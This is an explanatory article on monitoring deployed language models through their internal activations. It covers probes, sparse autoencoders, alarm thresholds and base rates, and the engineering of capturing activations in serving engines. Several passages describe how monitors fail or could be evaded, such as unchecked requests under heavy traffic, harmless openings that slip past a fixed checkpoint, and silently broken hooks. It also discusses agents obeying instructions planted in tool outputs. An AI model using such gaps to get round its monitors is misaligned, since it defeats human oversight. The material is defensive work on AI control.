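# Monitoring deployed language models through their internal activations

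## Activations, probes and the basic terms of monitoring

Activation monitoring is a way of supervising a language model while people are using it. As the model answers a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A second program, usually a very small one, uses these numbers to flag requests that the operator should block or examine more closely. Such a request might ask for help with a cyberattack, or contain an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a web page for an AI agent to find. A common safeguard against these requests is another language model that classifies the text of the conversation. An activation monitor can replace that classifier or screen traffic for it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of such monitors in Google's public Gemini models.

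### One request through a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first replaces each token in the prompt with a list of numbers, called an embedding, from a table learned in training. The length of the list, written *d*, is fixed for a given model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, *d* is 4,096 (*Stream2LLM*, 2026).

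These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text: for each position it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and forms a weighted sum of what is there. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write for position *i* and layer *l* as

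$x_i^{mid,l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1})$

$x_i^{l} = x_i^{mid,l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{mid,l})$

The running total at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the entire prompt.

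Like other work in the field, *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides serving a request into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all 1,000 prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, and each new token goes through all the layers before the next can follow. The serving software stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *Stream2LLM* puts the size of this cache at about 4 GB for a single request of 32,000 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B.

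During prefill, a monitor can evaluate the prompt before the user receives any of the answer. During decode, it gets one new vector per layer at each step and can evaluate the answer as the model generates it.

An activation is the vector of *d* numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. (Researchers also use the word for other intermediate values, such as those inside the feed-forward block, but monitors usually read the residual stream.) For the 1,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B computes 1,000 × 32 × 4,096 residual-stream numbers, or about 131 million, counting one vector per layer. At two bytes each, they take up about 262 MB. Most monitors use far less of this data. Kramár and colleagues use a single layer from the middle of the model, which comes to about 8 MB for this prompt. The KV cache does not contain these vectors, and the GPU soon reuses the memory they occupy,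 so a monitor has to copy or use them as the model computes them, through a piece of code called a hook.

Reading activations requires control of the running model, because they exist only inside the machines that run it and an ordinary user receives text. Anyone can get that control over an open-weight model by downloading its parameters and running it, while the developer controls a closed model.

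### Why read activations when the text is there?

One reason to monitor activations is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. The model has already computed its activations by the time a monitor needs them, so the only extra computation is the monitor's own. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) describes the added computation for the simplest monitors as practically nil. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its monitors need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Both estimates exclude the work of getting the activations out of a busy GPU.

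The more ambitious reason for monitoring activations is that they may make some facts easier to detect than the text does. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that for a fixed model the activations are a deterministic function of the input tokens. Anyone with the same weights and tokens could recompute them, so an ideal classifier with the full text would gain nothing from having them. But real classifiers are far from ideal, and a fact that takes a lot of work to derive from the text may be present in an activation in a form that a tiny classifier can detect. Gao calls this accessibility. Activations also contain extra information when the text monitor lacks part of the input, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), but giving the monitor the full input would remove that advantage.

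So the claim needs testing on actual monitors, and some early evidence is favourable. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of activation monitors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the two kinds of score helped even when the text classifier was the weaker of the two. But two classifiers with different designs and training will often make different mistakes, whatever their inputs.

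Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. In their main task, a model gave a one-token verdict on whether the writer of an online anecdote had behaved wrongly, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint from the user. A monitor then had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer, using only the second run. The researchers trained one monitor on the activations from that run and others on activations that the same model computed from altered versions of the transcript: a paraphrase, the same words combined into a single message, and the same conversation with an extra system prompt.

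They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, the monitor with the original activations reached 0.96, the two whose transcripts kept the exact wording reached 0.95, and the one with the paraphrase reached 0.88. Across all the models and both tasks, the monitor with the original activations scored higher than the best alternative, but by no more than 0.014. The advantage was often larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour.

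Running the model over the same text again could recover most of what the monitor needed. The comparison monitors still used activations, so this does not show that a classifier working from text alone would have kept up. But Oldfield and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which activations did not consistently improve on text-only baselines. Their own test covered two-way choices with no written reasoning, and the results may well be different for an agent doing a long task. For now, the argument from cost looks much stronger than the other.

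### From a vector to a verdict

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector usually have no clear meaning, so a monitor needs a way to convert 4,096 of them into a yes or a no.

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on labelled examples. The developer collects requests marked harmful or harmless, runs the model over them, saves the activations at a chosen layer and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes its score as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Each token in a request gets its own score, so the developer also has to choose how to combine them, for example by taking the mean or the highest. How well a probe works depends heavily on its training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

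A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as accurately as possible from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called features. After training, a researcher or another language model reads the texts in which a feature is active and writes a description of it, such as "requests for malicious code". A monitor can then raise an alarm when particular features are active and use their descriptions to explain the alarm. The explanation is only as accurate as the descriptions, however, and the dictionary may have no feature for the harm the operator wants to detect.

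An anomaly detector scores each new activation by its distance from a collection of activations that the developer gathered from traffic known to be acceptable. This requires no examples of the harm, so it may catch misuse that nobody foresaw. But distance is an imperfect measure of harm, so the detector may give a high score to a harmless request in a rare language and a low score to a harmful one in everyday wording.

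### Thresholds and error rates

All three methods produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the value above which a score counts as an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it misses, so a monitor with a false negative rate of 10% catches 90% of them. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

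AUROC avoids the choice of threshold altogether. In Gao's notation, with $S^+$ the score of a random harmful case and $S^-$ that of a random harmless one,

$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$

AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors but can be misleading when choosing one. If every harmful request scores higher than 95% of harmless requests and lower than the remaining 5%, the AUROC is a high 0.95. But a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless requests would be above every harmful request's score, so the monitor would catch none of them.

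A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. In one of Gao's experiments, monitors had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget. That sample is small (Gao had planned on at least 40 positive cases), but McKenzie and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on larger datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

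### When harm is rare

Even a false positive rate of 1% is far too high for most services, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 in 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

With the same 90% detection, the outcome depends on the false positive rate as follows.

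| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy, an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit what an intrusion detector can do more than missed attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the field still prone to the mistake two decades later. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as predictive monitors, calculates its results assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate, about 99% of the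 alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct.

Very low false positive rates are hard to reach and verify. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false positives to 5% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases, and 0.01% requires about 30,000. The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the sample. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false positives produced between 18.7% and 20%.

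Checking a conversation repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless conversation *n* times, with an independent chance *p* of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. A rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten checks. Checks within one conversation are seldom independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a false positive rate still means little without knowing whether it is per check or per conversation.

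A monitor therefore needs either a very low false positive rate or a second check behind it. If a slower and better classifier examines the 1,090 alarms in the example, confirms 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. About 89% of the remaining alarms are then correct, and the slower classifier has run on only about one request in a thousand, but nine more harmful requests are missed. The calculation assumes that the second classifier does not make mistakes on the same harmless requests as the first, which is why evidence that probes and text classifiers make different errors is valuable.

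Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues recommend it for their own probes, which they consider unsuitable for use alone where a false positive directly affects a user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a defence against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, which combines a cascade with linear probes. The paper reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, at least 400 of those 500 requests would be harmless.

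## How activations are captured while a model is serving requests

To monitor a model's activations, the operator has to choose which ones to copy, add code to the model to copy them, match each copy to its request, and run the monitor on the copies. A researcher with one model and one prompt can do this in about ten lines of Python, but on a busy service the same code may capture nothing or slow the model to a fraction of its normal speed.

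Activations are hard to capture because of the inference engine, the software that serves a model to many users at once. The leading open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, get much of their speed from optimisations that break simple capture code. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, resorted to its own modified version of SGLang, which it describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

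### Choosing a layer, a place and the tokens

Within a layer, the most common place to read activations is just after the feed-forward block. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 published methods for reading or changing a model's internal values, and most work there. Others use the attention block's output, or the scores some models use to route each token to specialised sub-networks. The right place depends on the monitor. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses activation monitors to detect and refuse harmful requests. Its probes use the input to the feed-forward block in layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, while its sparse autoencoder uses the residual stream after layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B.

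The operator also has to choose which tokens to capture activations from. Capturing only the last prompt token uses the fewest resources, and its vector can contain information from all the tokens before it. A monitor that averages over the prompt needs a vector for every prompt token, and one that tracks the answer as it is generated needs a new vector at each decode step.

These choices determine how much data there is to handle. For Llama-3.1-8B, with its 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 two-byte numbers, the volume is

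$4{,}096 \times 2 = 8{,}192$ bytes (8 KiB, or about 8 kB) per token per layer

$8{,}192 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ bytes (256 KiB) per token for all layers

$262{,}144 \times 10{,}000 \approx 2.6$ GB per second at 10,000 tokens a second

At this rate, a server would produce about 226 TB of activations a day across all layers, or 7 TB a day (82 MB per second) from one layer. The last prompt token at one layer takes only 8 KiB per request, however long the prompt is. If requests average 1,000 tokens, the server handles ten a second and the monitor needs 82 kB per second, about 32,000 times less than for all tokens at all layers.

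Larger models produce more activation data. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. The activations for a single 1,500-token sequence take up 1.97 GB, or about three times that if the researcher also keeps the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

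### A hook in ten lines

PyTorch, the library in which developers write most open models, represents each layer as an object called a module. It can call a function of the user's choice whenever a module finishes its work. Such a function is a forward hook:

```python
saved = {}

def copy_activation(module, inputs, output):
    hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["layer 16"] = hidden.detach().to("cpu")

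layer = model.model.layers[15]     # counting starts at 0
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(copy_activation)
model(**prompt)                    # the hook runs during this call
handle.remove()
```

For one prompt of 1,000 tokens, `hidden` is a block of 1 × 1,000 × 4,096 numbers. `.to("cpu")` copies it from the GPU to main memory. One more line of code would apply a linear probe to the last prompt token by multiplying the last of the 1,000 vectors by the probe's weights.

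A hook of this kind can copy only a module's inputs and outputs, not values computed partway through it. Its author also has to know exactly what the module returns. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, runs in vLLM, which keeps the hidden state and the residual as two separate tensors (blocks of numbers) whose sum is the residual stream. The hook above would take only the first tensor and save the wrong vectors without any error message.

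### What goes wrong on a busy server

A forward pass, one run of the model over its current tokens, consists of many small GPU operations, and the CPU normally has to launch each one. To avoid that delay, the engine records the whole sequence in advance as a CUDA graph, for a fixed set of batch sizes, and replays the recording for every later pass. The replay runs only GPU operations, so it skips the hook, which is a Python function. The hook may run only once, while the engine makes the recording. An operator can make the hook work by switching the graphs off and running the model in eager mode, but everything else then runs more slowly.

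A hook that silently stops working is dangerous in a safety monitor, because the absence of alarms suggests that nothing is wrong. To detect this failure, Zhang and colleagues write the current step number next to each copied activation. If the number is not the expected one, the system treats the check as failed. They tested this by disabling the capture for 384 requests and removing a single observation from another 32. In all 416 cases, the user would have received a fixed refusal instead of an unchecked answer.

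Copying activations to main memory causes another delay. Calling `.to("cpu")` makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished its queued work and delivered the data. The CPU can't launch anything new while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work. With a hook on each of 32 layers, this happens 32 times at every decode step.

Even a successful copy may contain several people's data, because engines use continuous batching. At each step they combine all active requests into one tensor, and they admit new requests as soon as others finish. Suppose user A has sent a 500-token prompt while users B and C are each waiting for their next token. The hook receives 502 rows, the first 500 for A, the next for B and the last for C. At the next step A has only one row, so B's data moves from row 501 to row 2.

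Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that stored evidence by row instead of by request and didn't clear it when a new request took over a row. The probes were unchanged, but 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. The service would have released 878 answers that the correct version refused, all to prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When the evidence was stored by request, they found no mix-ups in 37,488 runs.

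Caching also leaves gaps in the captured activations. Many requests to one service begin with the same system prompt, so the engine keeps the attention keys and values for that shared beginning and starts its computation where the prompts diverge. If 800 of 1,000 prompt tokens are in the cache, a hook gets only 200 vectors, and a probe meant to average over the whole prompt will score only those 200 tokens. The engine may also split a long prompt over several steps (chunked prefill), so the hook gets the activations in pieces. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by reading the activation at the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes.

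Some monitors need attention scores, the weights that each token assigns to earlier tokens. Attention Tracker, for example, looks for prompt injection by measuring how much weight certain attention heads give to the original instruction. But vLLM and SGLang normally compute attention with FlashAttention, which works through the scores in small blocks in fast on-chip memory and then discards them. The full table of scores never reaches the GPU's main memory, so a hook can't copy it. Storing the table would also take a lot of memory, since for 16,000 tokens, one attention head in one layer has 256 million scores, or 512 MB.

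When a large model doesn't fit on one GPU, engineers put different layers on different GPUs or divide the calculations within each layer among them. A hook on one GPU may therefore capture only part of an activation vector, or nothing if the chosen layer is on another GPU.

### Python callbacks and plug-ins

Interpretability researchers often use NNsight or TransformerLens instead of writing PyTorch hooks by hand. NNsight lets a researcher describe which internal values to save or change as the model runs. TransformerLens replaces the model's code with its own version that has hooks throughout. Both run Python on the CPU during the forward pass, so they run without CUDA graphs. That hardly matters when a developer is collecting activations from a few thousand prompts to train a probe, but it makes them a poor choice for serving a model to the public.

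vLLM-Hook, an open-source project led by IBM researchers, adds similar access to vLLM. The operator writes a configuration file that names the model and the layers, attention heads or tokens to capture. A "worker" inside the engine saves the data, and an "analyzer" turns it into a score. For Attention Tracker, the worker saves the queries and keys from which the model computes its attention, and the analyzer recomputes the scores for the few heads that matter.

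The original version of this plug-in, v0, used Python hooks. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, judged it unusable for online serving even at one request per second. Their assessment does not apply to the current design, which Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*. By default, the new version reserves a fixed piece of GPU memory for each captured layer and includes the copying operation in the CUDA graph. Python hooks remain available in eager mode.

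The choice of tokens also affects the delay. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project's public description from before v1, reports that when the plug-in captures only the last token, the delay does not change with prompt length. Other plug-ins let each request specify what to capture. vLLM-Lens, described on its package page as a *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, accepts a list of layers and returns their residual-stream vectors along with the model's response.

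### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM has had its own way of saving activations since version 0.18, and it grew out of a feature for speeding up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks the guesses in parallel. Some draft models guess better when they receive activations from the large model, so vLLM already contained code for passing these on.

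According to Schmitt-Ulms in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the extraction feature reuses that code by setting up a dummy draft model with a dummy attention layer. This layer stores the vectors it receives in its own KV cache instead of computing attention. A KV connector, which vLLM otherwise uses to move cache data between machines, then writes the vectors to disk. Because vLLM handles the vectors as ordinary cache data, it reserves memory for them in advance and keeps them matched to their tokens.

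Storing the activations still takes up GPU memory that could have served more users. In Schmitt-Ulms's example, activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B for an 8,000-token sequence take up 268 MB. Because the dummy takes the place of a draft model, the operator presumably can't use real speculative decoding at the same time.

The first release of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved only the prompt's activations and made the engine wait while they were written. The later documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists an option to include generated tokens and describes writing in the background. It also requires operators to turn off chunked prefill, although Schmitt-Ulms had named compatibility with chunked prefill as an advantage of the design.

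The feature produces one file per request, containing the tokens and their activation vectors. This is convenient for collecting a probe's training data or auditing traffic later. To block requests, an operator would also have to build a system that reads each file, scores it and withholds the answer from the user until scoring is done.

### Exporting in the background

Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib for operators who want a lot of internal data from a live service. To capture activations, a developer inserts small modules called HookPoints into the model's own code, either in the middle of a layer or at its edges. Each HookPoint launches a GPU operation that copies the tensor to another part of GPU memory. The engine records this operation in its CUDA graph with the model's other operations, and repeats the copy whenever it replays the graph.

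The GPU writes the copied activations to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that it fills from start to end before returning to the start. When a copy is complete, the GPU adds a short entry with the data's position and length to a second ring buffer, located where the CPU can check it with little overhead. A background thread on the CPU checks for new entries and moves the data to main memory in batches while the model continues with the next tokens.

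The copied data has no labels, because attaching them on the GPU would slow the model down. But the engine's scheduler has already chosen which requests and tokens will be in each step, so DMI-Lib puts labels with this information in a CPU queue before the step begins, in the order the HookPoints will run. When a tensor arrives in main memory, DMI-Lib takes the next label from the queue, splits the tensor by request and can store the pieces in a database. If the model runs on several GPUs, DMI-Lib keeps separate buffers for each GPU and labels the data with the part of the model that GPU runs, so an analyst can reassemble the complete tensors later.

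None of this increases the capacity of the link between GPU and CPU. With 2.6 GB arriving every second and nothing leaving, a 2 GB buffer would fill in under 0.8 seconds. A larger buffer can absorb a burst, but if the model keeps producing data faster than the link can carry it, the operator has to slow the model or lose some data.

The simplest remedy is to switch off some HookPoints before the run starts, which removes their copying operations from the graph. If the buffer still fills up, DMI-Lib offers two policies. Under the default completeness policy, the model waits until the buffer has room. Under the best-effort policy, the model continues and DMI-Lib stops recording some requests. It can drop the newest requests first, on the reasoning that older ones are closer to finishing and will give complete records, or it can favour requests that match a pattern, such as a certain opening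 phrase. In either case, the CPU updates a list of requests to keep, and the GPU's copying operation reads the list at each step, so the graph doesn't change.

Dropping data is reasonable for research but much harder to justify for a safety monitor. Under the best-effort policy, some requests go unchecked when traffic is heavy, and an attacker could create heavy traffic on purpose. A monitor that has to cover every request should either copy so little data that the buffer never fills or accept the delays when it does.

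### Analysing inside the GPU graph

Running the monitor on the GPU and exporting only its result sharply reduces the amount of data to transfer. A linear probe turns 8 KiB of activations into one score of a few bytes. ORIGAMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, works this way. The developer writes a short description of where in the model the monitor reads, what it computes and under what condition it runs. A compiler then inserts the corresponding GPU operations into the model's code before the engine records its CUDA graphs. ORIGAMI keeps the scores on the GPU until the end of the step, then copies them to the CPU when the engine is exchanging data with it anyway.

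A recorded graph is fixed, but different requests may need different monitors. ORIGAMI therefore uses a table with one bit for each combination of request and monitor. Before each step, the CPU fills in the table to match the current batch, and each monitor processes only the rows whose bit is on. An operator can also switch off a monitor for all requests. ORIGAMI then disables the monitor's operations in the recorded graphs between two steps, without restarting the service, and can return its memory to the KV cache. This can free a lot of memory when the monitors are sparse autoencoders, five of which occupied 11.5 GB on each GPU in one test.

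Blum and colleagues also found a way to get at attention scores without storing the full table. Their FlashInspect is a modified FlashAttention that keeps only the scores above a threshold $\tau$. For a token with query vector $q$, the final attention score of an earlier token $c$ with key vector $k_c$ is

$p_c = \dfrac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_c = \dfrac{q \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d_k}}$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector and the sum covers every token that the query can attend to. FlashAttention works through those tokens in blocks and doesn't have the full sum until the last block. FlashInspect therefore compares each score with $\tau$ using the sum so far. As every new term is positive, the sum can only grow and a provisional score can only fall. A token that is below the threshold now can't end up above it, so FlashInspect can safely discard it. After the last block, a second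 operation recalculates the remaining scores and removes those that have dropped below $\tau$.

The scores for one token add up to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them can exceed the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, each token has at most 100 large scores. For the sequence of 16,000 tokens, that is at most 1.6 million entries per head and layer instead of 256 million. The provisional list can be longer, and if it overflows, FlashInspect marks the result for that request as incomplete.

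ORIGAMI is still a prototype. Its developers have to place the hooks by hand for each new type of model, it doesn't strictly separate the memory of different monitors, and it can't apply different monitors to requests that share a cached prefix. Zhang and colleagues' system also scores activations on the GPU, but its recorded graph includes only the copying of activations, and a separate GPU operation runs the probes after each forward pass. It supports fewer configurations than ORIGAMI and won't start if the operator has split the model over several GPUs or turned on speculative decoding.

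### Whether capture changes the output

Reading a model's activations can change its output, although it shouldn't. Yu and colleagues compared the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without hooks at various places. The output was bit-for-bit identical for most placements, including the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward block.

The exceptions came from an optimisation called fusion, in which a compiler merges several operations into one. Inside a merged operation, intermediate results can stay in 32-bit precision. A hook between two of the original operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory in the model's storage format. If that format has 16 bits, the result loses some precision, and later results may differ slightly. Yu and colleagues observed this for hooks on attention queries and keys when the model used a 16-bit format, but not when it used a 32-bit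 one. Blum and colleagues applied a looser test and found that ORIGAMI's output matched unmodified vLLM's token for token when no monitor was designed to change it.

Small numerical differences also affect the monitor. The GPU may add up the same numbers in a different order when the batch changes, so an activation depends very slightly on which other requests are being served. Zhang and colleagues submitted each of 852 prompts twice. Under normal settings, the probes gave the two copies different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the run. vLLM has a slower mode that removes the effect of the batch, and in that mode the decisions matched in all 5,964 pairs. An operator who wants to reproduce a disputed refusal would need that mode, or at least a record of the original score.

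### When the verdict arrives

A score is useful only if it arrives while the operator can still act on it.

| When the score is ready | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| After prefill, before the first token of the answer | Block the request, or pass it to a slower classifier while the user waits |
| During decode, with the text held back | Stop the model and send a refusal in place of the whole answer |
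| During decode, with the text already streaming | Stop the rest of the answer; the user keeps what has arrived |
| After the answer has gone out | Log the request, send it for review or restrict the account |

A check after prefill is the most attractive option for users because it barely delays harmless requests. It also suits AI agents, because a monitor can score each new tool result before the model decides what to do next. In one example from Ko and colleagues, a probe on the last prompt token estimates whether the agent's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. The agent software can then block that action. But this check covers only the prompt, and some harmless-looking prompts lead to harmful answers.

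Zhang and colleagues tried two schedules for monitoring the answer. Their checkpoint policy decides once, after 64 generated tokens, using evidence from the prompt and those tokens. Their "anytime" policy decides after every token and acts as soon as the score crosses the threshold, which in their tests happened after a median of 14 tokens. The checkpoint policy ignores everything after token 64, so an attacker could try to get a harmless opening followed by harmful instructions. The anytime policy keeps checking until the answer ends, but this gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. It refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, compared with 3.1% for the checkpoint policy. The two policies also combine their evidence differently, so the number of checks may not explain the whole gap.

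Short answers need a separate rule because they can end before a scheduled check. If the model finishes after 40 tokens, for example, a check at token 64 never runs. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the operator decides in advance whether to release such answers with a note in the log or refuse them. The system handles technical faults separately, and always refuses if a check fails because of one.

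These timings depend on where the monitor runs. When it runs on the GPU, the score can be ready before the model picks its next token. Zhang and colleagues use this to end an answer immediately by forcing the end-of-text token. A monitor that works on exported data always lags somewhat. If export and analysis take 200 milliseconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, it will have written ten more tokens by the time the result arrives. This delay is harmless if the operator is holding the text back, and usually acceptable for logging.

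Holding text back causes a delay, and users expect to see an answer appear word by word. Zhang and colleagues' implementation holds the whole answer until it is finished, so that a refusal can replace all of it. They also describe a compromise in which the service releases each token once the checks that cover it are complete. With a single check at token 64 and a speed of 50 tokens a second, the user would wait about 1.3 seconds and then see the rest as it is generated. With a check after every token, the delay would be barely noticeable, but a refusal halfway through could not replace the text the user had already received.

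## Measured costs of capture and analysis

A linear probe adds almost nothing to the model's own computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A probe with 4,096 weights needs about 8,000 operations, or one two-millionth of the model's total. Running a separate probe on each of 32 layers would add about one part in 60,000.

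A sparse autoencoder is much more expensive, because its encoder has a row of 4,096 weights for every feature in the dictionary. With 65,536 features, it needs

$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 0.54$ billion operations per token, or 3.4% of the model's work

$4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \times 2$ bytes $\approx 0.54$ GB of GPU memory for its weights

An operator who has already chosen the relevant features can avoid most of this. One of Zhang and colleagues' monitors reads only 15 of the 163,840 features in a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to imitate a feed-forward block. Calculating 15 features of the SAE above would take about 123,000 operations per token and 123 kB of weights, the same as 15 linear probes. This doesn't work for SAEs that keep only the highest-scoring features for each token, because the monitor has to calculate all the scores to find out which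 features those are.

### Why the measured cost can be far higher

Operation counts are a poor guide to the actual delay, because a capture method can also stop the engine from replaying its CUDA graph, stall the model while data moves to the CPU, or take up memory that the KV cache needs.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B decoded 1.26 times as fast with graph replay as without it, on an Nvidia H100 with a single request and 2,048 tokens of context. Replay saved about 3 milliseconds per step, a fifth of the time a step took without it. A monitor that forces the engine into eager mode loses that saving, however small the monitor is. The loss can be larger in prefill, where LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that two kinds of graph ran 1.70 and 1.93 times as fast as eager execution.

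Yu and colleagues measured how much of the delay comes from slower computation and how much from moving data. They timed one prefill step and one decode step of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 sequences of 128 tokens, using the Hugging Face library instead of a full serving engine.

| Capture method | Main cause of delay | Extra time in prefill | Extra time in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in option | Waiting for copies | 106% | 11% |
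| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | Loss of graph replay | 22% | 64% |
| PyTorch hooks | Both | 114% | 117% |
| Complete DMI-Lib | Little of either | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Waiting for copies slows prefill the most, because the activations of all 8,192 tokens arrive at once, so the first priority for a monitor that checks prompts is to copy little data. A monitor that checks every generated token has to preserve the graph. Losing it slows decode the most, since each step is short and the CPU's launch delays make up more of it.

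An SAE's memory use is easy to overlook because timing a single step doesn't reveal it. On Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with 0.54 GB of weights leaves room for about 4,000 fewer tokens in the KV cache. A busy server can then handle fewer requests at once, so its throughput would fall even if the SAE's calculations took no time.

### Exporting activations in bulk

Yu and colleagues designed their main benchmarks for an operator who wants activations from every layer. In the offline tests, they sampled 500 requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations and ran them through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an 80 GB H100. They captured seven values in each layer, which took 224 to 280 hooks per model.

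DMI-Lib's overhead was between 0.4% and 6.8%, compared with an average of 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for NNsight. NNsight also ran out of memory on the largest model at a batch size of 64. In an easier test, with one activation per layer and two more values from the end of the model, overhead averaged 1.9% for DMI-Lib and 39.1% for NNsight.

These percentages are relative to the Hugging Face library, which is much slower than vLLM or SGLang, so the same delay would be a larger percentage of either engine's time. Yu and colleagues also kept their database in main memory for this comparison. When they moved it to disk in a separate test, a run that had taken 384 seconds without a database took 403 seconds, about 5% longer.

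The online tests used vLLM, with requests arriving at random at average rates between 1 and 256 per second. Each system had to export the activations of every layer to main memory. At one request per second, the earlier version of vLLM-Hook took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for unmodified vLLM. Each later token took five to eight times as long as with unmodified vLLM. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, can export the same data through a debugging feature. With this feature on, it took 9.3 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-4B, about twice the 4.5 milliseconds of unmodified vLLM.

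DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. In one example, the time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. This is a good result, because at 16 requests per second and about 700 tokens per request, the server would be exporting roughly 3 GB of activations per second. But Yu and colleagues' main figure for online serving, an overhead of about 6%, applies only to moderate traffic.

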